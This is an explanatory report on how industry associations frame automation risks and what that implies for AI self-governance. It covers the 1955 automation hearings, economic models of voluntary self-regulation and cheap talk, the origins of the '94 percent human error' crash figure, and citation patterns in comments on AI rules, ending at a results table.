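# How industry associations frame automation risks, and what that implies for AI self-governance

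## What industry associations are and why they assess risk

An industry association, or trade association, is an organisation that competing firms in one sector fund to advance their common interests. Its work usually includes lobbying. Associations also tell legislators, regulators and the public how dangerous a new technology is, how many jobs it will eliminate and whether it needs a law, and their members nearly always have a financial stake in the answer. Associations have made such claims about automation, the transfer of human tasks to machines and later to software, for at least seventy years.

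### The 1955 hearings

In October 1955 a US congressional subcommittee chaired by Representative Wright Patman of Texas held nine days of hearings on how automation would affect employment and investment. Edgar Weinberg, a government analyst, summarised the testimony in an article collected in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Impact of Automation* (1960). He counted fourteen industrialists, six union leaders, three government officials and three academics among the witnesses. Two of the industrialists also held office in associations. Marshall Munce, vice president of the York Corporation, chaired the industrial problems committee of the National Association of Manufacturers. M. A. Hollengreen, who ran the Landis Tool Company, was president of the National Machine Tool Builders' Association, whose members made the automatic machines.

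Hollengreen told the subcommittee that automation in metalworking was just a general term for the steady improvement of machine tools. He pointed out that by the 1920s one machine could do ten to fifteen operations without anybody moving the work by hand. If automation is nothing new, its harms are nothing new either, and the history of machine tools such as the lathe is evidence about its effects over the next decade.

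Munce granted that some "reallocation of job opportunities" was inevitable, but he said that about 2 percent of manufacturing workers quit every month, so a firm could shrink without dismissing anyone by not replacing them. That rate adds up to roughly a quarter of the workforce in a year, which seems to leave ample room for such reductions. He added that automation would be a blessing if nobody distorted it with "unwise and unnecessary efforts to thwart its effects".

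The unions also gave figures. Walter Reuther, then president of the Congress of Industrial Organizations, expected output per hour of work, which had been rising by 3 to 4 percent a year, to rise by 5 or 6 percent or more. That would displace over three million employees a year if the economy did not grow along with it. According to *Automation*, a report in Time magazine the following week, he gave the example of an engine-block line on which 41 workers did what had once taken 117. W. P. Kennedy of the railroad trainmen reported that one modernised freight yard in North Carolina had cut its yardmen by 35 percent. Joseph Beirne of the communications workers forecast that the Bell telephone companies would employ 100,000 to 115,000 fewer people by 1965 if business grew only at its modest 1954 rate.

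The two sides disagreed about what the record showed, but neither opposed the machines or proposed a law to control their introduction. The day after Reuther testified, Benjamin Fairless, the chairman of U.S. Steel, told a Chamber of Commerce meeting in Pennsylvania that fears like Reuther's were "just plain silly". He said the number of telephone operators had grown by 79 percent between 1940 and 1950, even as dial telephones spread. That may well be right, but it doesn't address Beirne's forecast, which was about the decade to come. Fairless also noted that jobs had grown by 35 percent in fifteen years while the population grew by 22 percent. But his count starts in 1940, when the United States had not yet recovered from the Depression, and almost any employment series that starts then rises steeply, regardless of automation.

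Munce's argument has a different weakness. Attrition protects people who already have jobs by leaving fewer openings for people looking for one, and the subcommittee estimated that the labour force was growing by more than 750,000 workers a year. Workers also quit less in a recession, when firms most want to shrink. The weakness in Reuther's case was that his figure of 5 or 6 percent productivity growth was a forecast. His starting figure agreed with that of the Secretary of Labor, James Mitchell, who put average productivity growth from 1947 to 1953 at between 3.1 and 3.6 percent.

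The Joint Committee on the Economic Report's *Automation and Technological Change* (November 1955) found that automation would directly affect only a small fraction of the labour force but would cause many individuals real hardship. It recommended no "broad-gage economic legislation", on the ground that the Employment Act of 1946 already committed the government to high employment. It also recommended that industry accept the cost of displacing and retraining workers as a charge against its savings from automation. The manufacturers thus avoided new legislation, and nobody had the power to enforce the recommendation on displacement costs that the unions had gained.

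Seventy years later the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2025), in *Lessons From 1955*, took these recommendations as a model for AI policy that would keep the economy growing, help workers adapt, monitor developments closely, and avoid reflexive regulation. He is right that the members were unusually broad for their day, and he calls the responsibility they placed on industry perhaps their boldest idea. The precedent has two limits. The members advised against legislation "at this stage of the investigation", during a boom, and warned that a recession would magnify every problem they had described. They also examined only five matters: displaced workers, purchasing power, the sharing of productivity gains, the structure of business, and investment. Frazier complains that lawmakers now spend too much attention on hypothetical long-term risks, but the 1955 recommendations don't support that complaint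 because the members never considered such risks.

### What an association does

Member firms fund an association through dues, which often rise with a firm's size, and a board of their executives usually sets its policy. A permanent staff does the daily work, and committees of employees from member firms supply the expertise. Munce and Hollengreen were typical in that each spoke for an industry while drawing his salary from one company in it. An association's view of a risk is therefore one that its members, especially the larger ones, can accept.

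Lobbying is the older of an industry association's two roles. In its own history, the National Association of Manufacturers (2022) describes a 1907 resolution that called industrial organisations to a conference on the government's growing habit of dealing with industry through "rigid legislation". The conference led to a permanent council. Governments have sometimes encouraged industries to organise. In 1933, according to BBB National Programs' *Trade Associations and the Growing Role of Industry Self-Regulation*, Congress invited associations to draft "codes of fair competition" for their trades, under a statute that the Supreme Court later struck down. After the Second World War, associations built up lobbying offices in Washington, and many also took on training, certification and technical standards. BBB National Programs runs self-regulation schemes and naturally thinks well of them,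 but it concedes that outsiders sometimes find an association's efforts self-serving.

The second role is informing the public, which manufacturers had begun doing well before the hearings. The National Association of Manufacturers' *Calling All Jobs* (1955), a pamphlet with a foreword from November 1954, opens with a choice between Frankenstein and Eli Whitney, the inventor of the cotton gin. It attributes the fear of machines to a "Frankenstein complex" and traces it from rioting scribes in Paris to machine-breakers in Nottinghamshire. It then cites figures showing that between 1850 and 1953 the American population grew sevenfold and the number of workers ninefold. Its "unfounded complaints" include a remark by Senator Joseph O'Mahoney blaming science and invention for unemployment. O'Mahoney sat on the subcommittee that called Munce as a witness eleven months after the date of the foreword.

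The pamphlet acknowledges that machines destroy jobs and gives industry some responsibility for drying up "temporary pools of unemployment". But it also frames the issue, meaning that it selects which causes, harms and remedies its audience considers. It presents the trouble as mostly fear and the remedy as mostly better schooling, and calls automation "a magical key to creation, not a blunt instrument of destruction". It promises the public a shorter working week, whereas most of the industry witnesses told Congress that demand for new goods would leave the week much as it was for some time. The unions were asking the subcommittee for a cut to 32 hours. The pamphlet's promise and the industry testimony can both be true, because the pamphlet looked as far ahead as 1975 and the witnesses were talking about the near term.

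### What an association is not

People often use "industry body" for several different things. A standards body writes technical specifications that are mandatory only when a contract or law requires them. The International Organization for Standardization, for example, set the dimensions of A4 paper. A self-regulatory organisation makes rules for its members and can punish them, as FINRA does when it fines American stockbrokers or expels them from the trade, under the supervision of a federal agency. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a firm to make or keep, such as the big soft-drink makers' 2006 promise to take full-calorie soda out of American schools.

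Real organisations mix these functions. The American Petroleum Institute lobbies for oil companies and has also written more than 800 technical standards, many of which federal and state regulators have copied into their own rules. When such a body assesses a risk, it matters which function the assessment serves. Engineers drafting a valve specification have to produce something that works because their own firms will install the valve, whereas a lobbyist testifying against a bill has no such check.

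### Who bears which risk

"Automation risk" covers harms of at least four kinds, and they land on different people.

Accidents first harm the people near the machine, such as operators, passengers and pedestrians. The firm then bears much of the cost through lawsuits, insurance premiums and wrecked equipment.

Job losses from automation affect the workers who are replaced, applicants who are never hired, and whole communities. The 1955 subcommittee heard that automation in Detroit meant unemployment in South Bend, Indiana, and it blamed the switch to diesel locomotives for part of the persistent unemployment in Altoona, Pennsylvania. The firm that automates bears little of this loss unless a union contract or a statute makes it pay.

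Automation can disrupt markets in two ways. First, it can favour firms rich enough to buy it, as Reuther feared. Vannevar Bush, president of the Carnegie Institution, told the same hearings that small firms might gain instead, because large, heavily automated firms become inflexible. Second, in finance, a faulty trading program can move prices within minutes and cause losses for investors who had never heard of it.

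Loss of human control means that a system acts in ways its operators cannot correct or stop. A small failure is an ordinary accident, but a large one, of the kind that some AI researchers fear from future systems, would harm everyone, including people in countries where the developer has no customers or legal duties. Insurers could not cover the damage, and courts could not make the developer pay for it.

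### Why regulators ask the industry

Officials who want to know how often a machine fails, or what a guard rail would cost, usually have to ask the manufacturer, which keeps the failure logs and test results and employs most of the engineers who can interpret them. In 1955, a congressional subcommittee of five members, assisted by one economist, learned from a machine builder that a new 350-foot production line carried out 555 operations on an engine block. A Ford vice president told the subcommittee that two of the company's engine plants had fewer production workers in 1954 than in 1950, and many more skilled maintenance staff. The members acknowledged that their evidence was inconclusive on whether automation would squeeze out small businesses, and they asked the government for better statistics on productivity and on shifts between occupations.

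An agency can narrow this gap by hiring engineers, running its own tests or making firms report, as far as its budget and statutes allow. But its staff must still know which records to ask for. An association can help because competitors who would never show one another their records may let it pool them, and officials then receive one submission instead of many. As a result, the first estimate of a danger, and of what it would cost to reduce it, tends to come from the firms that would pay. In 1955, unions partly corrected for this because their members worked in the freight yards and telephone exchanges and could count the lost jobs themselves.

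Industry estimates matter all the more because of how American agencies make rules, a procedure called notice and comment. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency publishes its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and cites the law that gives it the power to act. Anyone may then send written comments, commonly for thirty to sixty days. The agency must consider them, answer the significant ones, and publish the final rule with its reasons. For most of the costliest rules, it must also estimate costs and benefits, and a White House office reviews the result. A firm or group that the rule harms can then sue, and a court can throw the rule out as "arbitrary" or "capricious" if the agency ignored an important objection. So when an association files a detailed estimate of cost or danger, the agency must address it or risk losing in court.

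The AI industry has begun to form its own bodies. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, works on the safety of the most capable models. In September 2026, six AI companies made the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a set of voluntary pledges, at the White House. According to press reports that month, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning a self-regulatory organisation, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

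### What kinds of evidence there are

Several kinds of evidence help show how far to believe industry associations about risk. Economic theory can establish when an association would gain by telling the truth, but not whether a particular one has told it. To find that out, researchers compare public statements with internal papers that have emerged through lawsuits or leaks. Regulators' decisions show which industry claims survived official scrutiny, and forecasts of costs or job losses can be compared with what happened after the rule or machine arrived. It is harder to tell whether firms in voluntary programmes behaved better because they joined or joined because they already behaved well, but statistics and experiments can help. Case histories of industries that police themselves, such as nuclear power, give detail that averages hide, but they cover few cases and rely heavily on hindsight.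 For AI companies, the most direct evidence is an audit of whether a company did what it promised.

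## Economic theory: when an association has reason to tell the truth

Suppose the makers of a machine know that it injures people more often than the public believes. If their association published the true rate, sales would fall and a law might follow. Under some conditions, publishing would still be in their interest, and economists have described several mechanisms that help identify those conditions. Most of the original works are about subjects other than honesty, such as pollution, share prices, or the difficulty of getting people to pay for what they all want, so applying them to risk assessments requires some inference.

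### Who pays for the study

A good study of a danger helps every firm in the industry, including the firms that paid nothing towards it. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that unless a group is small, or something forces or specially rewards its members, "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests". The political economist Elinor Ostrom, who spent much of her career studying the exceptions, notes that this soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

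Suppose a safety study costs 50 and is worth 100 to the industry as a whole. If the industry consists of a hundred equal firms, each gains 1 from the study, and none will pay 50 to get it. If one firm has 60 percent of the sales, it gains 60, so it pays for the whole study and chooses the questions, and the small firms read it for free. Associations reduce the problem by reserving some benefits, such as training or certification, for members and spending part of the dues on work that benefits the whole industry.

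Candour has the same structure. A firm that shares its failure records bears the risk of embarrassment or a lawsuit alone, while everybody learns from what its engineers found. So even when an industry would be better off with an honest shared record, each firm would rather the others disclosed first.

### When one firm's accident hurts the others

Ostrom's case studies showed that Olson's conclusion is too strong as a general rule. Users of some fisheries, forests and water supplies did make rules and keep them, where they could negotiate, watch one another and enforce what they had agreed. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King argued that firms in an industry also share a reputation they need to protect. Outsiders often cannot tell a careful firm from a careless one, so they blame both. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the founding chairman of the nuclear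 operators' institute said, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

Barnett and King tested the idea on 735 firms with chemical operations and 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. For each accident, they measured how far other firms' share prices departed from their expected path over the next five days. The turning point was the gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, in December 1984, which killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3 percent. In the five years after it, the loss was about 1.1 percent, close to the 1.4 percent that the firm at fault typically lost over the whole period. From 1990, when the industry had a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care, the loss to other firms was negligible. The pre-Bhopal figure is the least certain,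 since only about 4 percent of the observations come from that period.

A shared reputation gives every firm a stake in its rivals' safety, and so a reason to find out which of them are careless. It is less clear that it gives them a reason to tell the public, because an industry can protect its reputation either by having fewer accidents or by making people less alarmed when one happens. Barnett and King found that the programme reduced the damage to other firms' shares when the firm at fault was a member. They think disclosure was the reason, through plant tours before an accident and quick information after it. They also cite studies in which members cut their pollution no faster than non-members. Members' own shares were no better protected than anyone else's, so other firms benefited without joining.

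The reputational motive probably works best for dangers that will become obvious anyway. If an association calls a chemical plant safe and the plant explodes, the public finds out almost immediately. But if it says that automation will eliminate few jobs and many then disappear over fifteen years, hardly anyone can trace the losses to a particular firm or claim.

### Keeping a law away

Firms can adopt a voluntary programme to make a stricter law less likely. Economists sometimes call this preemption, and this report calls it forestalling regulation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) modelled it as a three-stage game in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2000. First, identical firms choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Second, consumers see the cut and decide whether to organise. If they do, both sides lobby and the government sets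 a compulsory level. Third, the firms produce and sell. Because a political fight takes money and effort, consumers will accept a smaller voluntary cut than they could have won by law, and the firms take advantage of this.

How much the firms offer depends on how hard it is for consumers to organise. If it is very hard, consumers pose no threat and the firms offer nothing. As organising gets easier, the firms offer more. If it gets very easy, buying the consumers off may cost more than fighting them, and the firms may again offer nothing.

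The core of this fits into one firm's arithmetic. A law would cost the firm 10, and a voluntary programme costs 4. Without the programme the chance of a law is 0.6, so the firm expects to pay 6. With it the chance falls to 0.1, and the firm expects to pay 4 plus a tenth of 10, which makes 5. It joins. But if the chance of a law was only 0.3 to begin with, the firm expects to pay 3 by doing nothing, which is less than the programme costs even if the programme removes the threat altogether. It stays out. With these numbers the threat has to exceed one half before joining pays. (If money spent on the programme also counted towards complying with the law, the threshold would drop a little, to 0.46.)

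The size of the danger matters in that calculation only to the extent that it changes the chance or cost of a law. A firm that follows the calculation will admit to a small danger that legislators are worried about but not to a large one they have never heard of.

Maxwell and colleagues looked for the effect in American emissions of seventeen toxic chemicals that no rule then limited. Emissions fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992. Emissions per dollar of output were lower in states where more people belonged to the Sierra Club or the Natural Resources Defense Council, two conservation groups, and this held after they adjusted for the possibility that pollution itself affects membership. Forestalling would produce this pattern, but so would firms in those states having customers or employees who cared more about the environment.

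They also found that when forestalling succeeds, consumers and firms can both end up better off because they don't waste money lobbying against each other. I expect an association would like this result, but it depends on the voluntary cut being binding.

In their examples, a firm builds a cleaner process into its factory, or sells an environmental group the right to dictate how it logs a forest. If a firm can quietly drop its programme after the bill fails, consumers have given up a law and gained nothing in return.

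A voluntary programme isn't proof of forestalling, either. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) shows that when a government offers firms publicity and technical help for reaching environmental goals, it may be using a weak tool because political opposition has already ruled out a tax. In that case no threat remains to forestall, and the programme is a sign that the industry has already defeated the tax.

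### The least willing member

The arithmetic above assumed that one firm's choice decides whether the programme works, which is seldom true in an association of twenty. If a single firm's departure raised the chance of a law only from 0.1 to 0.15, that firm would expect to pay 1.5 instead of 5, so it would leave. It stays only if its departure would raise the chance by 0.4 or more. Similarly, in Maxwell and colleagues' model, firms cannot sustain the level of effort that would suit them jointly unless they coordinate. Without coordination, they can sustain only lower levels, at which each firm can see that its own contribution is what prevents the law.

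Members of an association also differ from one another, unlike the firms in that model. Suppose a programme costs most members 4 but costs a firm with old plants 8, and one conspicuous refusal would revive the bill. Joining is worth at most 5 to any firm, so the firm with old plants refuses. The other members could subsidise it or try to punish it, though Barnett and King point out that American antitrust law often forbids an industry body to sanction firms. They could also water the programme down until it costs that firm less than 5. An association tends to drift towards this last option, as long as legislators still seem satisfied, because it takes no money and causes no quarrel.

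Statements about risk drift in the same way, because a statement made in every member's name cannot contain a sentence that any indispensable member would resign over. The drift stops when the association can do without the member who objects, and a firm that pays a large share of the dues is harder to lose than a small one.

### What a listener can learn from a claim

Officials know all this, or should, and discount what they hear. Economists call a claim "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a well-informed sender and a listener whose decision affects them both. It shows that the sender reports only a range in which the truth lies, and that the report can be more informative when the two sides want more similar things. Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected mistakes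 in one of the proofs, and the theorem still holds.

An example shows why a regulator can't rely on exact figures from an association. Suppose a danger can lie anywhere from 0 to 100, with all values equally likely, and only the association knows the true value. The regulator wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants, and the association wants them 10 points laxer. If the regulator believed exact figures, an association that knew the danger was 60 would report 50. The regulator would learn to add 10, the association would subtract more, and soon the figures would mean nothing.

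The association can still report truthfully if it may say only "below 70" or "above 70". A regulator who hears "below 70" sets the rules at the middle of that range, 35, and one who hears "above 70" sets them at 85. If the danger is 69, the association wants rules at 59, which is slightly nearer to 35 than to 85, so it truthfully says "below 70". If the danger is 71, it wants rules at 61, which is slightly nearer to 85, so it truthfully says "above 70". When the two sides' interests are 10 points apart, at most two messages can work, and when they are 5 points apart, three can. At 25 points or more, the regulator learns nothing. "Below 70" also covers a much wider range than "above 70", so a regulator learns less from it.

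Often the question is simply whether a technology is safe. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 technologies are unsafe, and that an association calls all 800 safe ones safe but also calls 90 percent of the unsafe ones safe. It then calls 980 technologies safe, of which 180 are unsafe, so for a listener who hears "safe", the chance of danger falls only from 20 percent to about 18 percent. If checking cuts the false assurances to 20 percent of the unsafe technologies, the association calls 840 technologies safe, of which 40 are unsafe, and the chance falls to about 5 percent. The same assurance is more informative in the second case because of the checking.

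Checking also weakens the motive to lie. If a false "safe" is worth 3 to the members and they would lose 10 if exposed, lying benefits them only when the chance of exposure is below 30 percent. Third-party verification, meaning checks by someone whom the firm does not control and who has enough access to find a false claim, raises that chance. It can also change the game to one in which the informed side can withhold facts but cannot falsify them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes the models that Grossman and Milgrom introduced in 1981 in these terms. In such a game, a listener who knows that test results exist can treat silence as bad news.

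Another remedy is to ask somebody with the opposite bias. Lu (2017) extended Crawford and Sobel's model to several senders and concluded that a listener benefits from consulting those with small, opposing biases, though even they won't reveal the full truth. The 1955 subcommittee did something like this when it heard both manufacturers and unions, although neither side's bias was small.

### Warnings that burden competitors

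When an association's only motive is to play dangers down, its warnings are very good evidence of danger. In the example above, it never warned about a safe technology, so anyone who heard a warning could be certain that the technology was dangerous. That inference fails if somebody profits from the alarm.

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explained how a firm can profit by raising its competitors' costs. Selling below cost to drive out a competitor loses money now for uncertain profits later. Raising the competitor's costs is profitable at once, even if he stays in business, because a rival with higher costs produces less, which raises the price. Salop and Scheffman say that a mandatory product standard may shut rivals out at almost no cost to the dominant firm. Suppose a safety rule adds $2 to the cost of each unit a large firm makes and $5 to the cost of each unit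 its small rivals make. If the price rises by $3, the large firm earns $1 more on every unit it still sells and the rivals earn $2 less. If buyers would go elsewhere at the slightest increase, the price cannot rise and the large firm gains nothing.

One of their cases concerns machines and labour directly. Oliver Williamson analysed the dispute behind *Pennington*, a coal-industry case that the US Supreme Court decided in 1965. He argued that an industry-wide wage contract hurt the small, labour-intensive firms more than the large ones, which relied more on capital. A firm that has already automated can therefore accept higher wages more easily.

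Now suppose an association or its dominant members issue warnings to burden rivals, and warn about 10 percent of technologies whether or not they are safe. Out of 1,000 technologies, they warn about 20 unsafe ones and 80 safe ones. A listener who hears a warning should still put the chance of danger at 0.2, the same as before. If the association warned about 10 percent of the unsafe technologies and 5 percent of the safe ones, the chance would rise to one in three. So a warning from an interested party can be informative, but only to the extent that the danger affects whether the party issues it.

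Critics of the large AI laboratories make this kind of charge when they call the companies' cooperation on safety a cartel. *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984) gives a reason to be careful with it. A rule can make consumers better off while enriching one group of producers, so a firm's expected profit from a rule doesn't show that the rule is bad. The paper also offers a way to clear a firm of the charge. A producer gains from a rule only if the rule raises the price by more than it raises that producer's own average cost. If no plausible figures satisfy that condition, profit from hobbling competitors cannot be the motive, though the rule might still be a poor one.

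### Rules on the maker and rules on the user

With many technologies, one firm makes a general-purpose product and others adapt it for hospitals, factories or banks. The first firm has an obvious reason to prefer rules on uses, which fall on its customers, to rules on the technology, which apply to everything it sells. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) identifies another reason for this preference, and a cost to the public.

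In the model, an AI developer brings a system to some level of safety, and a specialist then raises it further for a particular market. Each firm's cost grows with the square of the improvement it makes. Safer products earn more, and the two firms share the revenue. In the simplest case, with equal costs and an even split, the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.50. Each firm earns a profit of 0.1875.

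A regulator then orders the specialist, and nobody else, to reach a safety level of 0.49, which is lower than the market had already achieved. The developer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 whatever level it starts from. If the firms still split revenue evenly, the model's formulas imply that the developer does no safety work and makes 0.245, while the specialist does all of it and keeps about 0.005. Safety falls to 0.49. Laufer and colleagues work through a version in which the firms also bargain over the split. In that version, the developer does almost as much work as before but takes about 88 percent of the revenue, so its payoff roughly doubles, to 0.37, and safety again ends at 0.49.

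A fall of 0.01 is trivial, but a lower floor does more damage. At a fixed even split, a floor of 0.38 lowers safety to 0.38. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, every split that leaves both firms a share has some floor that lowers safety. They also prove that a floor on the specialist at or above the unregulated level can never lower safety, so the problem is weak rules placed on the specialist alone. When they added performance as a second quality and simulated 49,686 games, floors just under the unregulated level still backfired if they fell mainly on the specialist.

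Floors of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist raise safety to 1 and give each firm 0.25 at an even split. Both firms gain, but they would not reach this outcome on their own, because the specialist moves last and would do better by doing less than it promised. A law makes the promise credible, which gives firms an honest reason to ask for one. But a developer who can bargain hard makes more under the weak rule on specialists, 0.37 against 0.25. An upstream firm is therefore about equally likely to argue for regulating uses whether or not it believes the argument, and officials should give the argument little weight as evidence about where the danger lies.

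The model represents safety as a single number and assumes that buyers pay for it. Where they don't, the developer has no reason to do safety work even without a rule, so there is no voluntary safety work for a weak rule to reduce.

### What the evidence can test

If associations create voluntary programmes to forestall regulation, the programmes should appear and tighten when a bill has a real chance of passing and weaken after it fails, whether or not the danger has changed. They should also reduce the demand for law, a prediction that Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested in experiments on voters, activists and government officials (*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*). If the motive is to protect a shared reputation, programmes should follow accidents and also benefit firms that don't take part. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*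 examines ten years of chemical-industry data, which fit the idea that firms take part to maintain something that benefits the industry generally.

If an association's statements are cheap talk, its estimates should understate danger and overstate the cost of rules, with the largest errors where nobody could check. Its members should also be more candid in their private papers than in their public ones. If firms back a rule to raise their rivals' costs, the rule should burden those firms least.

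These predictions overlap. Innes and Sam (2008) list reasons a firm might cut pollution voluntarily, including to deter lobbyists, to bring on standards that hurt competitors, and to avoid lawsuits or boycotts. One programme can serve all of these purposes, so its timing rarely shows why it exists. It helps more to know who resisted it and what happened to it after the threat passed.

The models mostly treat a firm as a single rational decision-maker, but its engineers, lawyers and sales staff may hold different views of the same machine, and some would resign before signing a false report. The cheap-talk models also assume that the sender knows the truth. But Munce and Reuther did not know in 1955 how many jobs automation would eliminate, and an association can be badly wrong in good faith, particularly if its staff hear mostly from people who like the product.

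They also handle very large disasters poorly, because a firm cannot lose more than it is worth. If a firm worth 10 runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of doing 100,000 of damage, the public's expected loss is 100 and the firm's is 0.01, and no plausible fear for its reputation will close that gap. Barnett and King's share-price data don't test this, because the two left Bhopal out of the sample as too extreme.

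## What associations say in public and what other documents show

Theory predicts that firms will be franker in private than their association is in public. Testing this requires comparing associations' public statements with documents in which the same industries had reason to be careful or did not expect an audience. On driverless vehicles, factory robots and AI, associations and their members repeatedly use six frames, at least two of which were in use by 1955.

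### Six recurring frames

The best-known framing is human error. Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020) reported that Patrick McKenna of the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials told a Senate committee in February 2020 that "over 90 percent of fatal vehicle crashes are a result of human error". His association represents highway departments rather than carmakers, but according to Vice, promoters of driverless cars use a nearly identical figure as their main argument. People who argue this way count the mistakes that a machine would prevent but leave out the ones it would introduce, because those don't appear in the records of human drivers.

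Robot makers prefer to talk about jobs. Their American trade body, the Association for Advancing Automation, called a 2015 white paper *Robots Fuel the Next Wave of U.S. Productivity and Job Growth*. Both claims in that title would have fitted the manufacturers' pamphlet of the 1950s. The job claim is about the total number of jobs, so it can be true even if a welder in one town loses his job while a programmer in another gains one.

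In March 2023, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's commission on AI recommended new laws only as necessary to "fill gaps in existing law". It also warned that a failure to regulate AI would do harm. Congress's joint committee had reasoned similarly in 1955, when it pointed to the Employment Act. The strength of the argument for relying on existing law depends on what that law can do. Negligence law makes a firm pay after an injury, but it gives no official the right to inspect the machine beforehand.

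A related argument is that rules would come too early. Commenting in 2024 on SB 1047, a California bill about the largest AI models, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the immaturity of the science of testing such models was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". This argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that existing law is enough, since nobody can be confident that current law covers a danger they cannot yet measure. The AI Now Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, complained that large parts of the industry fought even this narrow bill "with all their might". Amodei, however, told California's governor in August 2024 that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs.

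In May 2023, Christina Montgomery of IBM gave a Senate subcommittee the standard version of another frame, asking for rules on specific uses of AI, "not regulating the technology itself". There is a good case for this, because the same model can write a birthday poem or recommend a drug dose, and only the second needs regulating. The approach works less well for dangers the model poses whoever uses it, such as help with making a weapon. Laufer and colleagues' model also gives reason for caution about rules that bind only the developer's customers.

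The remaining frame is foreign competition. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the claim that nations must "abandon safety oversight to win the AI race". But foreign competition can also justify asking for more government involvement. In March 2025 the Association for Advancing Automation cited competition from China when it asked Congress for a national robotics strategy, with a federal office and tax incentives. Hearing that a rival is ahead does little to help a legislator judge whether a particular safety rule would slow anyone down.

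Associations can repeat an argument because it is convenient or because it is correct, and quotations alone can't show which. The human-error claim is easier to check because it includes a number.

### Where the 94 percent came from

Between 2005 and 2007, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, sent investigators to the scenes of crashes involving cars and other light vehicles. According to Singh's *Critical reasons for crashes investigated*, they examined a weighted sample of 5,470 crashes that represented about 2,189,000 nationwide. For each crash they recorded one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that led to the collision.

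They assigned that reason to a driver in an estimated 2,046,000 crashes, or about 93.5 percent. NHTSA rounded this to 94 percent when it published the figure in February 2015. They assigned it to vehicles and to the environment in about 2 percent of crashes each.

The environment's share is small largely because investigators record only the last failure before a crash. Suppose a driver goes too fast down a wide, straight road that encourages speeding, glances at his phone, misses a stop sign half hidden by a tree, and hits a van. A narrower road, a trimmed tree or an attentive driver would each have prevented the crash. Investigators would attribute this crash to the driver, and the road would not appear in the statistics. If they could record every such factor, the percentages would add up to far more than 100.

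Streetsblog pointed out that NHTSA's note said the critical reason was "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash". The note also said that none of the assignments was meant to blame the driver.

Others changed the verb that links human error to crashes. In a 1979 study, which Visual Expert identifies as the older source of such figures, driver error *contributes to* 92.6 percent of accidents. NHTSA stated on its web page about automated vehicles, which Vice quoted, that 94 percent of serious crashes are *due to* human error, and called this a "critical and tragic fact". McKenna changed the wording to *a result of* and applied the figure to fatal crashes, although the survey had not singled those out. When Streetsblog challenged him, he replied that he had only meant to stress everyone's part in preventing deaths. His members are highway departments, which design the roads,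 so they also had something to gain from a statistic that leaves roads out.

Companies also used the number. Waymo, the driverless-car company that grew out of Google, wrote in its 2017 safety report that 94 percent of American crashes involve human error, which is a fair description of what the survey found. But companies have little need to distort the statistic, because a federal agency has already done so on its own website.

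The sharpest objection came from another part of the government, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and has no power to write rules. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, tweeted "Stop with the 94%!" in October 2021. In January 2022 she told the Associated Press that the figure was misleading and that the Transportation Department should stop using it, according to TTNews' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*. Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022) explained that critics like her worry the figure implies crashes will stop only when people drive perfectly, and so draws attention away from road design and state law.

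Even if all of those crashes were entirely the driver's fault, an automated car would not prevent them all. NHTSA attributed 41 percent of the driver-related reasons to failures of recognition, such as inattention. A car that always noticed everything would prevent those crashes, which are a little under 40 percent of the total, not counting any new errors it made. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety is funded by car insurers, who pay for crashes and so have less reason than carmakers to exaggerate what the technology can do. In 2020 it estimated, by a different method, that cars that saw better than people and never became drunk or drowsy would prevent about a third of crashes. To prevent the rest, designers would have to make the cars put safety ahead of speed and convenience, for instance by driving more slowly than their passengers would like.

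### What trade groups cite

The 94 percent claim is a single case that critics chose because it was bad. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) took a more systematic approach in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, counting the sources that people cite when they write to American agencies about AI.

The researchers searched the government's daily journal for AI terms and kept 40 dockets from ten agencies, each the public file on one proposed rule or request for information. These had drawn 13,698 comments. The researchers removed 10,452 that ran to less than two pages, most of them from individuals, along with near-identical mass mailings, which left 2,664. A language model then extracted the citations. In 101 comments that the researchers had also annotated by hand, it found between 81 and 90 percent of the citations, depending on the type, and about a fifth of what it returned was wrong.

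They counted 26,540 citations: 14,403 to websites, 5,364 to research articles, 5,095 to government documents and 1,678 to laws or cases. Longer comments tend to cite more, so the researchers adjusted for length, as well as for organisations that comment repeatedly and for differences between dockets. The table gives each group's rate as a multiple of the rate for single firms. Brackets mark differences that could easily be due to chance.

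| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade groups and coalitions | 1.67 | (1.13) | 2.29 | 3.33 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.32 | 3.39 | 2.04 | 2.20 |
| Universities | 2.40 | 8.16 | (1.59) | (1.19) |
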